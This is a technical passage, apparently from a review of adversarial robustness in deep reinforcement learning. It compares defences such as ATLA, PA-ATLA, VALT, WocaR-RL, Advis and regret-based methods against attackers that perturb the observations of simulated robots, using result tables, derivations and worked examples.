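The attacker gets one update per round, so it never fully adapts to the current agent before the agent changes again. Zhang and colleagues did not try other ratios.

The simulator provides the true state, so the agent could learn from $s_t$ instead of $\hat s_t$. But that would correct its response to the true state rather than to the observation it acted on. Suppose a robot is leaning forward, the attacker makes it appear upright, and the robot falls because it takes a step suited to an upright body. The agent has to learn to step more cautiously whenever it observes "upright", because that observation may be false. If PPO updated the response to the true, leaning state instead, the agent's response to "upright" would stay the same, and it would fall again. Zhang and colleagues found that using $s_t$ to train the policy and its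 advantage estimates gave worse results, although they published no figures for this.

Because past observations can help an agent work out the true state, Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. In PPO's objective, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ then becomes $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, where

$$h_t = (\hat s_0, a_0, \hat s_1, a_1, \dots, \hat s_t)$$

is everything the agent has seen and done. When testing these agents, Zhang and colleagues gave the SA-RL attacker an LSTM too.

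### The tests of 2021

Zhang and colleagues ranked the 21 agents of each set-up by their lowest reward under four attacks: random noise, the critic-based attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa. They then ran 100 to 200 versions of SA-RL on the median agent only, so each set-up's SA-RL result comes from one agent, which was the median under weaker attacks. The table gives natural reward and the lowest reward across these five attacks and the snooping attack.

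| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Retraining with critic-based attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA, feedforward | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| PPO, LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
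| ATLA, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Training against SA-RL raised the attack reward on all four tasks, with or without an LSTM, but retraining with the critic-based attack lowered it on Hopper and Walker2d. This supports the suspicion that the earlier retraining of PPO agents failed partly because the attack was badly aimed.

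However, the learned attacker alone did not beat the smoothness penalty. Zhang and colleagues wrote that feedforward ATLA outperformed SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their table SA-PPO has the higher reward under attack on all four tasks. ATLA needed an LSTM to overtake SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, and both an LSTM and the penalty to overtake it on HalfCheetah and Ant.

An LSTM did little to help agents trained without an attacker, and on HalfCheetah it lowered their reward under attack. Ordinary training doesn't reward an agent for using its memory to check its observations, because those observations are always correct. With ATLA, the LSTM raised the reward under attack by between 248 points (Hopper) and 1,006 points (Walker2d).

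The penalty's contribution varied most, adding 20 points on Walker2d, 548 on Hopper, 2,321 on HalfCheetah and 3,049 on Ant. The penalty was added last, and it accounted for about two thirds of Ant's total improvement over plain PPO, though the shares could differ if the parts were added in another order. Ant has 111 numbers to perturb, so the training attacker was probably far from optimal, which left more room for the penalty to improve the result.

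The 2021 tests did not include an LSTM agent trained with the penalty but without an attacker, so they did not measure how much the attacker adds to the full version. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues trained such agents as a baseline in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025). Under the worst of eight attacks, these agents scored 1,528 on Hopper and 2,839 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,806 and 3,504 for ATLA with the penalty. On Ant, the agent trained without an attacker scored higher (3,196 to 2,408) after half as many simulation steps.

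On Walker2d, the baseline agent scored only 281, while ATLA (here without the penalty) scored 2,359. But that low score depends on how the test attackers were trained. The baseline agent scored at least 3,967 under six of the eight attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained with PPO. Its score fell below that only against SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained with another algorithm. Training with a learned attacker can protect against failures that the penalty misses, but the evidence that it does so on every task is weak.

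### A stronger training partner

Sun and colleagues replaced SA-RL with their PA-AD attacker, which learns faster when observations are large, and called the result PA-ATLA. They reported that PA-ATLA needs fewer training steps than ATLA and improves robustness on Atari at budgets up to 3/255.

They compared it with the full version of ATLA on the robots. The table shows the reward under each of the two learned attacks.

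| Task | ATLA: SA-RL / PA-AD | PA-ATLA: SA-RL / PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,058 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

On every task, each method did better than the other against the kind of attacker it had trained with. ATLA led by at most 243 points under SA-RL, while PA-ATLA led by more than 1,000 under PA-AD. Much of this difference probably arises because PA-AD is the stronger attack, so SA-RL does little harm to an agent that withstands it. The exception is Hopper, where SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD to the PA-ATLA agent, although SA-RL is the weaker attack on an undefended Hopper agent. The PA-ATLA agent seems to have specialised against the kind of attacker it trained with.

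Nakanishi and colleagues later retrained both methods with the published code and found a smaller benefit. PA-ATLA's worst score was higher than ATLA's on Ant (2,700 against 2,408) but lower on the other three robots. Their ATLA agent on Ant scored 2,408 under PA-AD, more than ten times the 220 that Sun and colleagues had measured at the same budget. Nakanishi and colleagues trained both new agents and new attackers, and either could explain the difference.

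### Overfitting to the attacker

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) raised the same concern in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* after seeing that a PA-ATLA agent had learned to hop on one of the Walker2d robot's two legs. They called this counter-intuitive and a possible sign of "overfitting to a specific attacker". An agent trained with their own method, WocaR-RL, which has no learned attacker, lowered its body instead.

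A strange gait by itself is weak evidence about robustness. Hopping may be a good way to stay upright when the readings for the other leg are unreliable, and the PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d did better than ATLA under the strongest attack in Sun and colleagues' tests. A sensible-looking posture doesn't guarantee robustness either, since Zheng and colleagues' IMAP attack toppled a defended Walker2d agent that kept its body low.

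A better test is to train new attackers against the finished agent. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021 with SA-RL attackers, and ATLA agents kept much of their reward, so their robustness was not limited to the attacker they had trained against. But the new attackers all learned with the same method as that original attacker, with learning rates within about a factor of three of the original's. PA-AD's results on Ant and Walker2d suggest that these attackers missed serious weaknesses.

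Liang and colleagues raised a related objection, that a learned attacker may never find the optimal attack. The agent then trains against an opponent that is too weak, and its training reward overstates its worst-case value.

### Whether the two networks settle

A solution to the game exists under some conditions, but taking turns need not lead to it. Suppose the agent chooses a number $x$ and earns $xy$, while the attacker chooses $y$ and earns $-xy$. Neither can gain by changing its choice alone only if both numbers are zero. Let each player in turn take a small gradient step towards more reward:

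$$x \leftarrow x + \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \eta x.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at $x=1$, $y=0$, the pair circles the solution about once every 63 rounds and never gets closer, so the quality of the final agent depends on when training stops. The example rules out a general guarantee of convergence, although neural networks trained on a robot task behave differently from two numbers.

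Zhang and colleagues reported that ATLA took more steps to converge than ordinary training but that it "does reliably converge" on their four tasks. They measured the full version's reward under the Robust Sarsa attack at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of training. On Ant, the reward never fell between measurements. On Hopper, it went from 716 to 631, 1,089, 3,181 and finally 2,244, so the agent was more robust to this attack at 80 percent of training than at the end. On Walker2d, it dropped from 1,744 to 739 midway through training before recovering to 3,239. These swings could come from cycling or from the ordinary instability of PPO, and one run per task is too few to tell which. Either way, testing several saved versions of an agent would be safer than assuming the last is the best.

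### The cost, and an attacker derived from the critic

ATLA roughly doubles the experience needed for training. A single batch contains data for both networks, but once the program updates the agent, the batch only shows how the attacker did against the old version. PPO needs data from the current pair, so the program collects a second batch. Nakanishi and colleagues count 10 million steps for ATLA on the three smaller robots and 20 million on Ant, compared with 5 and 10 million for plain PPO. Liang and colleagues reported that WocaR-RL needed half of ATLA's steps on the smaller robots and three quarters on Ant. ATLA needs the extra experience only during training, since the attacker is not used afterwards, and the increase matters less where simulation takes little compute.

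Nakanishi and colleagues removed the second batch with a method called VALT (virtual alternative training). VALT builds on soft actor-critic (SAC). Like DDPG, SAC learns from stored experience, but it also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions random. Alternating training works poorly with such algorithms because the attacker needs data from a fixed agent, while SAC updates the agent after every step.

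Their derivation starts from the fact that the attacker's reward is the agent's with the sign reversed. Leaving out SAC's bonus, let

$$V(s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, Q(s,a)$$

be the return when the true state is $s$ and the agent acts on $\hat s$. If $Q$ already assumes that the attack will continue, the attacker's value for showing $\hat s$ is exactly $-V(s,\hat s)$. The agent's critic therefore contains all the information that a separate attacker would have to learn from new experience. Nakanishi and colleagues proved that the agent's and the attacker's Bellman equations have the same solution with opposite signs.

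They then let the attacker choose a probability distribution $\nu(\hat s \mid s)$ and charged it for departing from a uniform distribution $p$ over the box:

$$\max_\nu\; \sum_{\hat s} \nu(\hat s \mid s)\left[-V(s,\hat s)\right] - \alpha\, D_{KL}(\nu \,\|\, p).$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, which introduces a multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

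$$-V(s,\hat s) - \alpha\left(\log\frac{\nu(\hat s \mid s)}{p(\hat s \mid s)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0,$$

and solving for $\nu$ gives

$$\nu^*(\hat s \mid s) = \frac{p(\hat s \mid s)\, e^{-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The agent's value under this attacker is a soft minimum,

$$\tilde V(s) = -\alpha \log \sum_{\hat s} p(\hat s \mid s)\, e^{-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha}.$$

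Suppose the box contains two observations, with values 10 and 8. At $\alpha = 1$, the attacker shows the worse one 88 percent of the time, and the soft minimum is 8.57. At $\alpha = 10$, it shows the worse one 55 percent of the time, and the soft minimum is 8.95, close to the plain average of 9. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the soft minimum approaches the true minimum of 8. The critic's training target is $r + \gamma \tilde V(s')$, so $Q$ accounts for future attacks, as the derivation requires.

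A robot's observation box contains infinitely many points, so Nakanishi and colleagues approximated $\nu^*$ in two ways. VALT-SOFT trains a small attacker network to match $\nu^*$ on stored states, so the attacker needs no experience of its own. VALT-EPS, derived from a different measure of distance than $D_{KL}$, has no attacker network. It mixes uniform noise with the worst observation found by two gradient steps on the critic.

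The table gives each method's lowest average reward under any of the attacks tried, for the agent with median results among the training runs. "Steps" are millions of simulation steps, listed in the order of the columns.

| Method | Steps | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, LSTM and penalty | 5 / 5 / 5 / 10 | 1,528 | 281 | 2,839 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 10 / 10 / 10 / 20 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 3,504 | 2,408 |
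| PA-ATLA | 10 / 10 / 10 / 20 | 1,020 | 1,625 | 3,235 | 2,700 |
| SAC | 0.5 / 1.5 / 1 / 3 | 2,979 | 337 | −51 | −1,953 |
| SAC and penalty | 0.5 / 1.5 / 1 / 3 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 2,026 | 68 |
| SAC with PPO attacker | 5.5 / 6.5 / 6 / 13 | 3,198 | 1,343 | 1,823 | −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 0.5 / 1.5 / 1 / 3 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 4,647 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 0.5 / 1.5 / 1 / 3 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 3,584 | 2,757 |

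VALT-SOFT beat ATLA on all four robots with between a twentieth and a seventh of the steps, although its lead on HalfCheetah was only 80 points. Much of the reduction in steps comes from SAC, which needs equally few without a defence. SAC also accounts for nearly all of the robustness on Hopper, where it scores 2,979 undefended. On Walker2d, the penalty alone did better than either version of VALT, and on Ant, the PPO agent with an LSTM and the penalty scored highest. VALT's clearest success is on HalfCheetah, where VALT-EPS scored 4,647.

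The fairest way to compare VALT-SOFT with alternating training is against the SAC agent that trained in turn with a PPO attacker. VALT-SOFT scored at least 1,700 points higher on every robot except Hopper, where it scored about 200 points lower. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that the two learners are hard to keep balanced when they train in turn, and that the softened attacker gives the agent a steadier target. They did not test this explanation separately.

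VALT learns from stored experience that comes from older agents under different perturbations, so it does not match what the current agent would meet under attack. When VALT-SOFT collected all its experience on Ant under perturbation, the agent became too pessimistic and training failed. An even mix of perturbed and true observations generally worked. VALT also relies on the critic to identify harmful observations, so an error in the critic misleads both the agent and its simulated attacker.

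## Optimising an estimate of the worst-case return

An ATLA agent learns how much attacks reduce its reward by training against an attacker, whereas WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) trains without one. The agent acts on true observations, and a second critic estimates how much reward it could still earn if an attack began. Liang and colleagues published the method in 2022, three years before VALT derived its simulated attacker from a similar critic.

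The motivating example is an agent with two routes home. One passes close to a bomb, the other keeps well away, and both earn the same reward when nobody attacks. A smoothness penalty limits how far an attacker can change each action, but next to the bomb a small change is enough to make the agent hit it. To prefer the safer route, the agent needs an estimate of its future reward under attack.

### The worst-case critic

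Like PA-AD, WocaR-RL deals with the actions an attacker can cause, not with the false observations themselves. Liang and colleagues define the set of actions that an attacker can induce in state $s$:

$$\mathcal{A}_{adv}(s) = \{a : \pi(\hat s) = a \text{ for some } \hat s \in B(s)\}.$$

The worst-case critic $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ estimates the return if the agent takes action $a$ now and the attacker does as much damage as possible from the next step on. Its training target is

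$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{adv}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a').$$

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and in the next state an attacker can induce either of two actions, worth 10 and 2. The worst-case target is $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. An ordinary DQN target would use the better action, giving $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. The value of 2 already accounts for later attacks because the critic learned it from worst-case targets.

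Liang and colleagues proved that repeated updates with this target converge to the exact worst-case value. The target needs only a recorded step and the current policy, so unlike ATLA's attacker, the critic can learn from steps the agent has already collected.

Convex relaxation gives the set of actions that an attacker may be able to induce. Suppose the bounds on a DQN agent's action values are 5 to 9 for steering left, 4 to 6 for driving straight and 1 to 3 for steering right. An attacker may be able to make the agent drive straight, because that action's value could be as high as 6 while the value of steering left could be as low as 5. The agent will never steer right, because the value of that action is at most 3. For a robot, the bounds enclose a box of possible actions, and 50 steps of gradient descent search this box for the action with the lowest worst-case value. The search takes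 18 percent of the training time.

### Using the estimate to train the policy

WocaR-RL adds a worst-case loss to the ordinary one:

$$L_{wst} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_t)\, \underline{Q}(s_t,a).$$

Minimising this loss makes actions with a high worst-case value more likely. Its weight, $\kappa_{wst}$, sets how much the worst case counts. Suppose the route past the bomb is worth 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst attack, while the detour is worth 8 and 7. With a weight of 0.5, the route past the bomb scores $10 + 1 = 11$ and the detour scores $8 + 3.5 = 11.5$, so the agent takes the detour. In the PPO version, Liang and colleagues added $\kappa_{wst}\,\underline{Q}(s,a)$ to the advantage and gradually raised the weight from 0 to 0.8, or to 0.5 on Ant.

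The DQN version has a separate network that chooses the actions and trains on a mixture of ordinary and worst-case values. The worst case enters only after the first third of training. (The printed formula attaches the weight to the ordinary value instead, which would reverse this schedule.)

WocaR-RL also keeps the smoothness penalty but multiplies it in each state by an importance weight,

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

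In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action hardly matters. The PPO version uses $V(s) - \min_a \underline{Q}(s,a)$ instead. The penalty also helps the worst-case loss, because an attacker can induce fewer actions when the policy is smoother, which brings the worst-case value closer to the ordinary one.

### Rewards and training costs

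Liang and colleagues tested the robots against random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, at the usual budgets. The table gives the natural reward and the lowest reward under any of the five attacks.

| Task | SA-PPO | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 / 856 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 / 2,512 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
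| Ant | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

WocaR-RL had the highest reward under attack on all four robots, although its lead over PA-ATLA on Ant was only 6 percent. It also needed much less training than PA-ATLA. On Hopper it took 2.3 hours and 2 million steps, compared with 5.2 hours and 5 million steps. On Ant it took 8.7 hours and 7.5 million steps, compared with 12.3 hours and 10 million steps. When PA-ATLA had only 7.5 million steps on Ant, its lowest reward was 1,765. WocaR-RL saved little time compared with SA-PPO, which took 3.0 hours on Hopper, for the same 2 million steps, and 8.9 hours on Ant.

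The comparison with SA-PPO may overstate the advantage of WocaR-RL. The WocaR-RL agents had an LSTM, while the SA-PPO rewards match those Zhang and colleagues published for agents without memory. Agents that combined memory with a smoothness penalty had already done well in other tests, so some of the gain may not come from the worst-case critic.

On Atari, at a budget of 3/255, WocaR-RL's advantage appeared mainly under the PA-AD attack. Its DQN agent scored 754 on BankHeist under that attack, compared with 489 for SA-DQN and 508 for RADIAL. Under PGD, all three agents kept nearly all of their score. Training WocaR-RL took about 18 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN and 17 for RADIAL. However, at least one of the baselines looks weaker than the original. On Freeway, at a budget of 1/255, PA-AD cut the score of Liang and colleagues' SA-DQN agent from 30 to 20.1. Zhang and colleagues had proved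 that no perturbation within the same budget could change their own agent's actions in the test episodes.

### Errors in the worst-case critic

The critic can be too pessimistic because convex relaxation may include actions that no allowed observation would induce. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using tighter bounds. If an impossible action lowers the minimum by 1 point at every step, the errors add up to an estimate about 100 points too low at $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent trained on this estimate may give up reward to avoid dangers that don't exist.

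The estimate can also be too optimistic. The proof concerns exact values, but the critic is a neural network trained without an attacker, so its training data includes few of the states an attacker would steer the agent into. On robots, gradient descent can also miss the worst action in the box. Liang and colleagues showed that the estimate rose and fell with the actual reward under PA-AD on Walker2d and Ant. But training normalises rewards, which put the two on different scales, so the comparison doesn't show whether the estimate was too high or too low.

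Andam and colleagues, who reimplemented WocaR-RL in 2026, found a more basic cause of optimism in the original code. The code computed the inducible actions for a perturbation of 0.01 on every robot, but the attack budgets range from 0.05 to 0.15. The critic therefore estimated the worst-case return against an attacker with between a fifth and a fifteenth of the real budget. Andam and colleagues also reported that the code lacked the importance weight, although this weight had improved robustness on all four robots in an experiment published by Liang and colleagues.

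### Advis: reweighting recorded play

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues introduced Advis (adversarial importance sampling), which also needs no worst-case critic. It estimates the return under attack directly from episodes that the agent played without an attack. Importance sampling is an old statistical technique that uses the recorded play of one policy to estimate how another would perform.

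Suppose an agent turns left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and a left turn earns 10 while a right turn earns nothing. An attack would make both turns equally likely. To estimate the average return under attack from games recorded without one, we give each left turn a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each right turn a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. If the agent turned left in eight of ten recorded games, the weighted average is $8 \times 0.625 \times 10 / 10 = 5$, which is the correct average under attack.

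Over a longer episode, the weight is the product of these ratios at every step:

$$\rho(\tau) = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi^{wc}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat J(\pi^{wc}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(\tau_i)\, R(\tau_i).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a recorded episode, $R(\tau_i)$ is its return and $\pi_{old}$ is the policy that produced it. The probability of an episode also depends on how the world responds to each action, but the probabilities of those responses are the same with and without an attack, so they cancel out. The agent therefore doesn't need a model of the robot's physics.

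RADIAL's rule sets the worst-case probabilities $\pi^{wc}$ by placing the mean action at the point within its bounds where a good action is least likely or a bad one most likely. In the earlier RADIAL example, the ratio was 0.37 for a good action and 1.13 for a bad one. RADIAL applies these ratios one step at a time, whereas Advis multiplies them, so an episode that depends on many good actions in a row gets very little weight.

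Andam and colleagues tried three ways of turning the estimate into a loss: maximising $\hat J(\pi^{wc})$, minimising its squared difference from the ordinary return, and penalising the difference only when the estimated return under attack is lower. None was best on every robot. An agent could minimise the last two losses by earning no reward with or without an attack, so they rely on the ordinary PPO loss to keep the natural reward up.

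### Weights that vanish or explode

Multiplying ratios can make the training signal erratic in long episodes, and an episode on these robots can last 1,000 steps. A ratio of 0.9 per step shrinks to 0.35 over 10 steps and to 0.00003 over 100, while a ratio of 1.1 grows to about 14,000 over 100. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate, or all of them can have almost no weight.

Andam and colleagues combined several remedies. They raised the perturbation budget from zero to its full value over the first three quarters of training, which keeps the ratios close to 1 while the policy is still fragile. They calculated the estimate over short windows of an episode, and they could cap extreme weights. They also tried other estimators, including one that multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions can't affect it. Another divides by the sum of the weights.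 Suppose two episodes have weights of 0.00003 and 0.00001 and returns of 1,000 and 3,000. The plain estimate is 0.03, but after division the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the estimate is 1,500. Dividing introduces a bias that shrinks with more episodes. In their tests, the estimators that divide generally gave more robust agents, and the one that combines both ideas had the lowest variance.

Restarting the weights with each window makes the estimate too optimistic, because it leaves out the damage an attacker would have done earlier in the episode. The estimate is also limited because the recorded states come from an undisturbed agent. If an attack would topple the robot but none of the recorded episodes contains a similar fall, no weighting can reveal the loss.

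The rule for $\pi^{wc}$ is also inexact. An attacker has to choose one false observation before the agent draws its action, but the rule picks a different mean for each action, as if the attacker knew the action in advance. This is pessimistic, but it also means that the resulting "probabilities" need not add up to 1. For example, suppose that the mean is normally 0, an attacker can move it between −0.3 and 0.3, and the standard deviation is 0.3. Suppose also that every positive action is better than expected and every negative one worse. The worst-case probabilities then add up to 0.16 for the positive actions and 0.90 for the negative ones, or 1.06 overall. Over 100 such steps, the average weight grows to about 270 when it should stay at 1. With positive rewards, the estimated return under attack can then exceed the natural return. Andam and colleagues saw such estimates early in training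 and attributed them to exploration. They call their estimators unbiased or consistent, but that would require $\pi^{wc}$ to be a probability distribution. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects their overall scale but not their relative sizes.

### How Advis performed

Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps with the same small network and attacked each with 2,328 learned attackers. The table gives each method's natural reward and its lowest reward under any attack.

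| Task | SA-PPO | RADIAL | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,106 / 615 | 3,317 / 596 | 2,600 / 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 / 401 | 3,114 / 543 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 6,403 / 185 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,054 / 4,028 | 4,294 / 1,934 | 5,666 / −89 | 4,781 / 4,111 |

Advis had the highest reward under attack on all three robots. On HalfCheetah it was 83 points ahead of RADIAL, with a standard deviation of 729. On Walker2d it led against the strongest attackers, but SA-PPO did better on average when the comparison included more than the strongest 2 percent. Each method had three training runs, and Advis had more design choices to tune, such as the loss and the estimator, which gave it more chances to do well.

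A smaller test used A3C instead of PPO and only the Robust Sarsa attack. Advis clearly beat RADIAL on Walker2d, by 2,170 points to 1,726, but on Hopper it scored almost the same as the agent trained with SA-PPO's penalty, 996 to 992.

WocaR-RL came last on all three robots. On HalfCheetah it scored −89, whereas Liang and colleagues had reported 4,269. The larger number of attackers could explain the drop, but so could the new agents' lack of memory or the new code that Andam and colleagues wrote for every method. They also stated that they added no smoothness penalty to the other defences, so it is unclear whether WocaR-RL kept its own weighted penalty.

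With batches of similar size, training on HalfCheetah took about 1.4 times as long with Advis as with plain PPO, compared with 1.9 times for SA-PPO, 2.1 for WocaR-RL and 3.9 for PA-ATLA.

### Minimising regret

Both methods reward the agent for a high return under attack. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this aim can make an agent too cautious, because it may sacrifice a lot of natural reward to raise the minimum slightly. They minimise regret instead, which they define as the return without an attacker minus the return with one:

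$$V_\pi(\hat s) - \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(\hat s).$$

Finding the policy with the smallest possible maximum regret would mean searching over every attacker, and the regret can't be broken down into single steps in the way that DQN needs. Belaire and colleagues therefore add up a simpler quantity. At each observation $\hat s$, they compare the reward for the chosen action $a$ with the lowest reward that the same action could earn in any state within the budget:

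$$\delta(\hat s) = R(\hat s,a) - \min_{s \in B(\hat s)} R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\delta(\hat s')].$$

Suppose a car earns 5 for accelerating if its distance reading is right and −1 if the car ahead is closer than it appears. Accelerating then adds 6 to the regret. Driving steadily earns 4 or 3 in the same two cases and adds only 1, so minimising regret favours keeping a distance over accelerating. But standing still earns 0 in both cases and adds nothing, so an agent that minimised regret alone would never move. The DQN version therefore trains one network for regret and one for ordinary value. A third network weighs value against regret to select one of the two networks' best actions.

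A highway-driving task illustrates what Belaire and colleagues were aiming for. All agents scored about 22 when undisturbed. An attack that perturbs only a few chosen moments changed RADIAL's action in 5 percent of attempts, yet RADIAL's score fell to 4.2. The PPO version of the regret method changed its action in 10 percent of attempts but still scored 18. Each agent faced only six to eight attempts, so the example hardly proves the argument.

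They also reported that random noise alone cut PA-ATLA's return on HalfCheetah from 6,289 to 3,414, while their own agent's return barely changed, from 4,426 to 4,387. Liang and colleagues had measured 6,215 for PA-ATLA under random noise at the same budget, so this evidence that PA-ATLA overfits is doubtful.

The simplified regret can be far too optimistic because it compares only immediate rewards. If a wrong step earns the same reward as a right one but makes the robot fall two steps later, the regret is zero. It can also be too pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible state at every step, including those where the observation is accurate.

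### Adversarial counterfactual error

Belaire and Varakantham revised the idea with Arunesh Sinha in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*. The adversarial counterfactual error is again the return without an attacker minus the return with one, but the second term now depends on the agent's belief $b$ about the true state. The quantity they minimise replaces the lowest reward in the box with the average reward under this belief:

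$$\delta(\hat s, b) = R(\hat s,a) - R(b,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\delta(\hat s', b')].$$

In the car example, if the agent assigns a 30 percent probability to the car ahead being closer than it appears, the expected reward for accelerating is $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 3.2$. The error is then $5 - 3.2 = 1.8$ instead of 6. PPO subtracts a multiple of the accumulated error from each advantage, so the agent is still trained to increase ordinary reward.

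A correct belief would require the transition probabilities and the attacker's strategy, so the method guesses it from the latest observation. The more successful version, A3B, scores each candidate state by how good an attack the observation would be from that state. Suppose the observation changes the agent's action as much as any perturbation of state $s_1$ could, but only a tenth as much as the best perturbation of $s_2$. An attacker in $s_2$ would have had better options, so $s_1$ is more plausible. A3B scores the two states 1 and 0.1, then converts these scores into probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29.

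This belief is biased towards pessimism. If the observation is true, it has not changed the action, so the true state gets the lowest possible score, 0. Scores normally lie between 0 and 1. When they do, no candidate can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another, so the belief stays close to a plain average over the box.

The error from looking only at immediate rewards remains. A theorem bounds the gap between $\delta$ and the full counterfactual error by $\gamma K \Xi/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the highest value of any state and $\Xi$ bounds how much the attack changes the distribution of the next observation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $K$ can be 100, which makes the bound $9{,}900\,\Xi$. No attack can reduce the return by more than 100, so the bound is informative only if $\Xi$ is below about 0.01. As with Theorem 5, $\Xi$ is probably larger than that for most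 attacks worth worrying about.

In the published tests, A3B had the highest reward under PA-AD of all the defences that don't adapt during testing: 2,580 on Hopper, 4,931 on Walker2d, 4,478 on HalfCheetah and 3,205 on Ant. WocaR-RL scored 2,387, 3,895, 4,148 and 2,779 on the same robots. However, the attackers seem to have been weak. They trained for only 500 episodes, and RADIAL scored higher against them on all four robots than it did in the tests of Liang and colleagues. On Walker2d, for example, it scored 3,703 rather than 1,395.

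Andam and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it "did not converge after 2 million training steps". The method needs two extra networks, one for the accumulated error and one to predict rewards in neighbouring states, and training them may take more steps or different settings.

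## Attackers who plan over time or leave the norm ball

In nearly all the tests so far, the attacker could choose any point in the box $B(s)$ at every time step, however much it differed from the previous choice. Many real disturbances change more gradually. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of wind, which is unlikely to blow hard from one side and then from the other a second later. The paper introduces attackers whose perturbations change only slightly from step to step. It also proposes a defence, GRAD, which trains growing populations of agents and attackers against each other.

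### The coupling constraint

Let $p_t = \hat s_t - s_t$ be the perturbation at time $t$. A temporally coupled attacker must meet two conditions:

$$\|p_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\|_\infty \le \bar\epsilon.$$

The first condition is the usual budget, and the second limits how fast the perturbation can change. Two points in the box never differ by more than $2\epsilon$ in any coordinate, so the second condition has no effect once $\bar\epsilon$ reaches $2\epsilon$. If $\bar\epsilon$ is close to zero, the attacker can add little more than a constant error. Liang and colleagues mostly used $\bar\epsilon = \epsilon/5$. With Hopper's budget of 0.075, this gives $\bar\epsilon = 0.015$, so the attacker needs ten steps to move a reading from its lowest allowed value to its highest.

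### Growing populations of agents and attackers

ATLA trains one agent and one attacker, each playing only against the latest version of the other, so the agent can forget how to handle an old attack once the attacker stops using it. GRAD keeps every agent and attacker it has trained. It adapts policy space response oracles (PSRO), a method for large two-player games that keeps a table of the average reward for every pairing.

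Suppose the table contains two agents and two attackers. Attacker L makes the robot seem to lean left, and attacker R makes it seem to lean right. The first agent earns 3,000 against L and 1,000 against R, while the second earns 1,500 and 2,000. In the Nash equilibrium, the first agent plays 20 percent of episodes and the second plays 80 percent, which guarantees an average of 1,800. The attackers can prevent the agents from averaging more than 1,800 by using L in 40 percent of episodes and R in the rest.

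GRAD then trains a new agent with PPO against attackers drawn in these proportions, and a new attacker against agents drawn in their own equilibrium proportions. If the new agent earns 2,200 against both L and R, it is a better choice than any mixture of the old agents until the new attacker is added. GRAD adds the new agent and attacker to the table, runs the missing pairings and recalculates the equilibrium. Ideally, this continues until training finds no new agent or attacker that improves its side's result.

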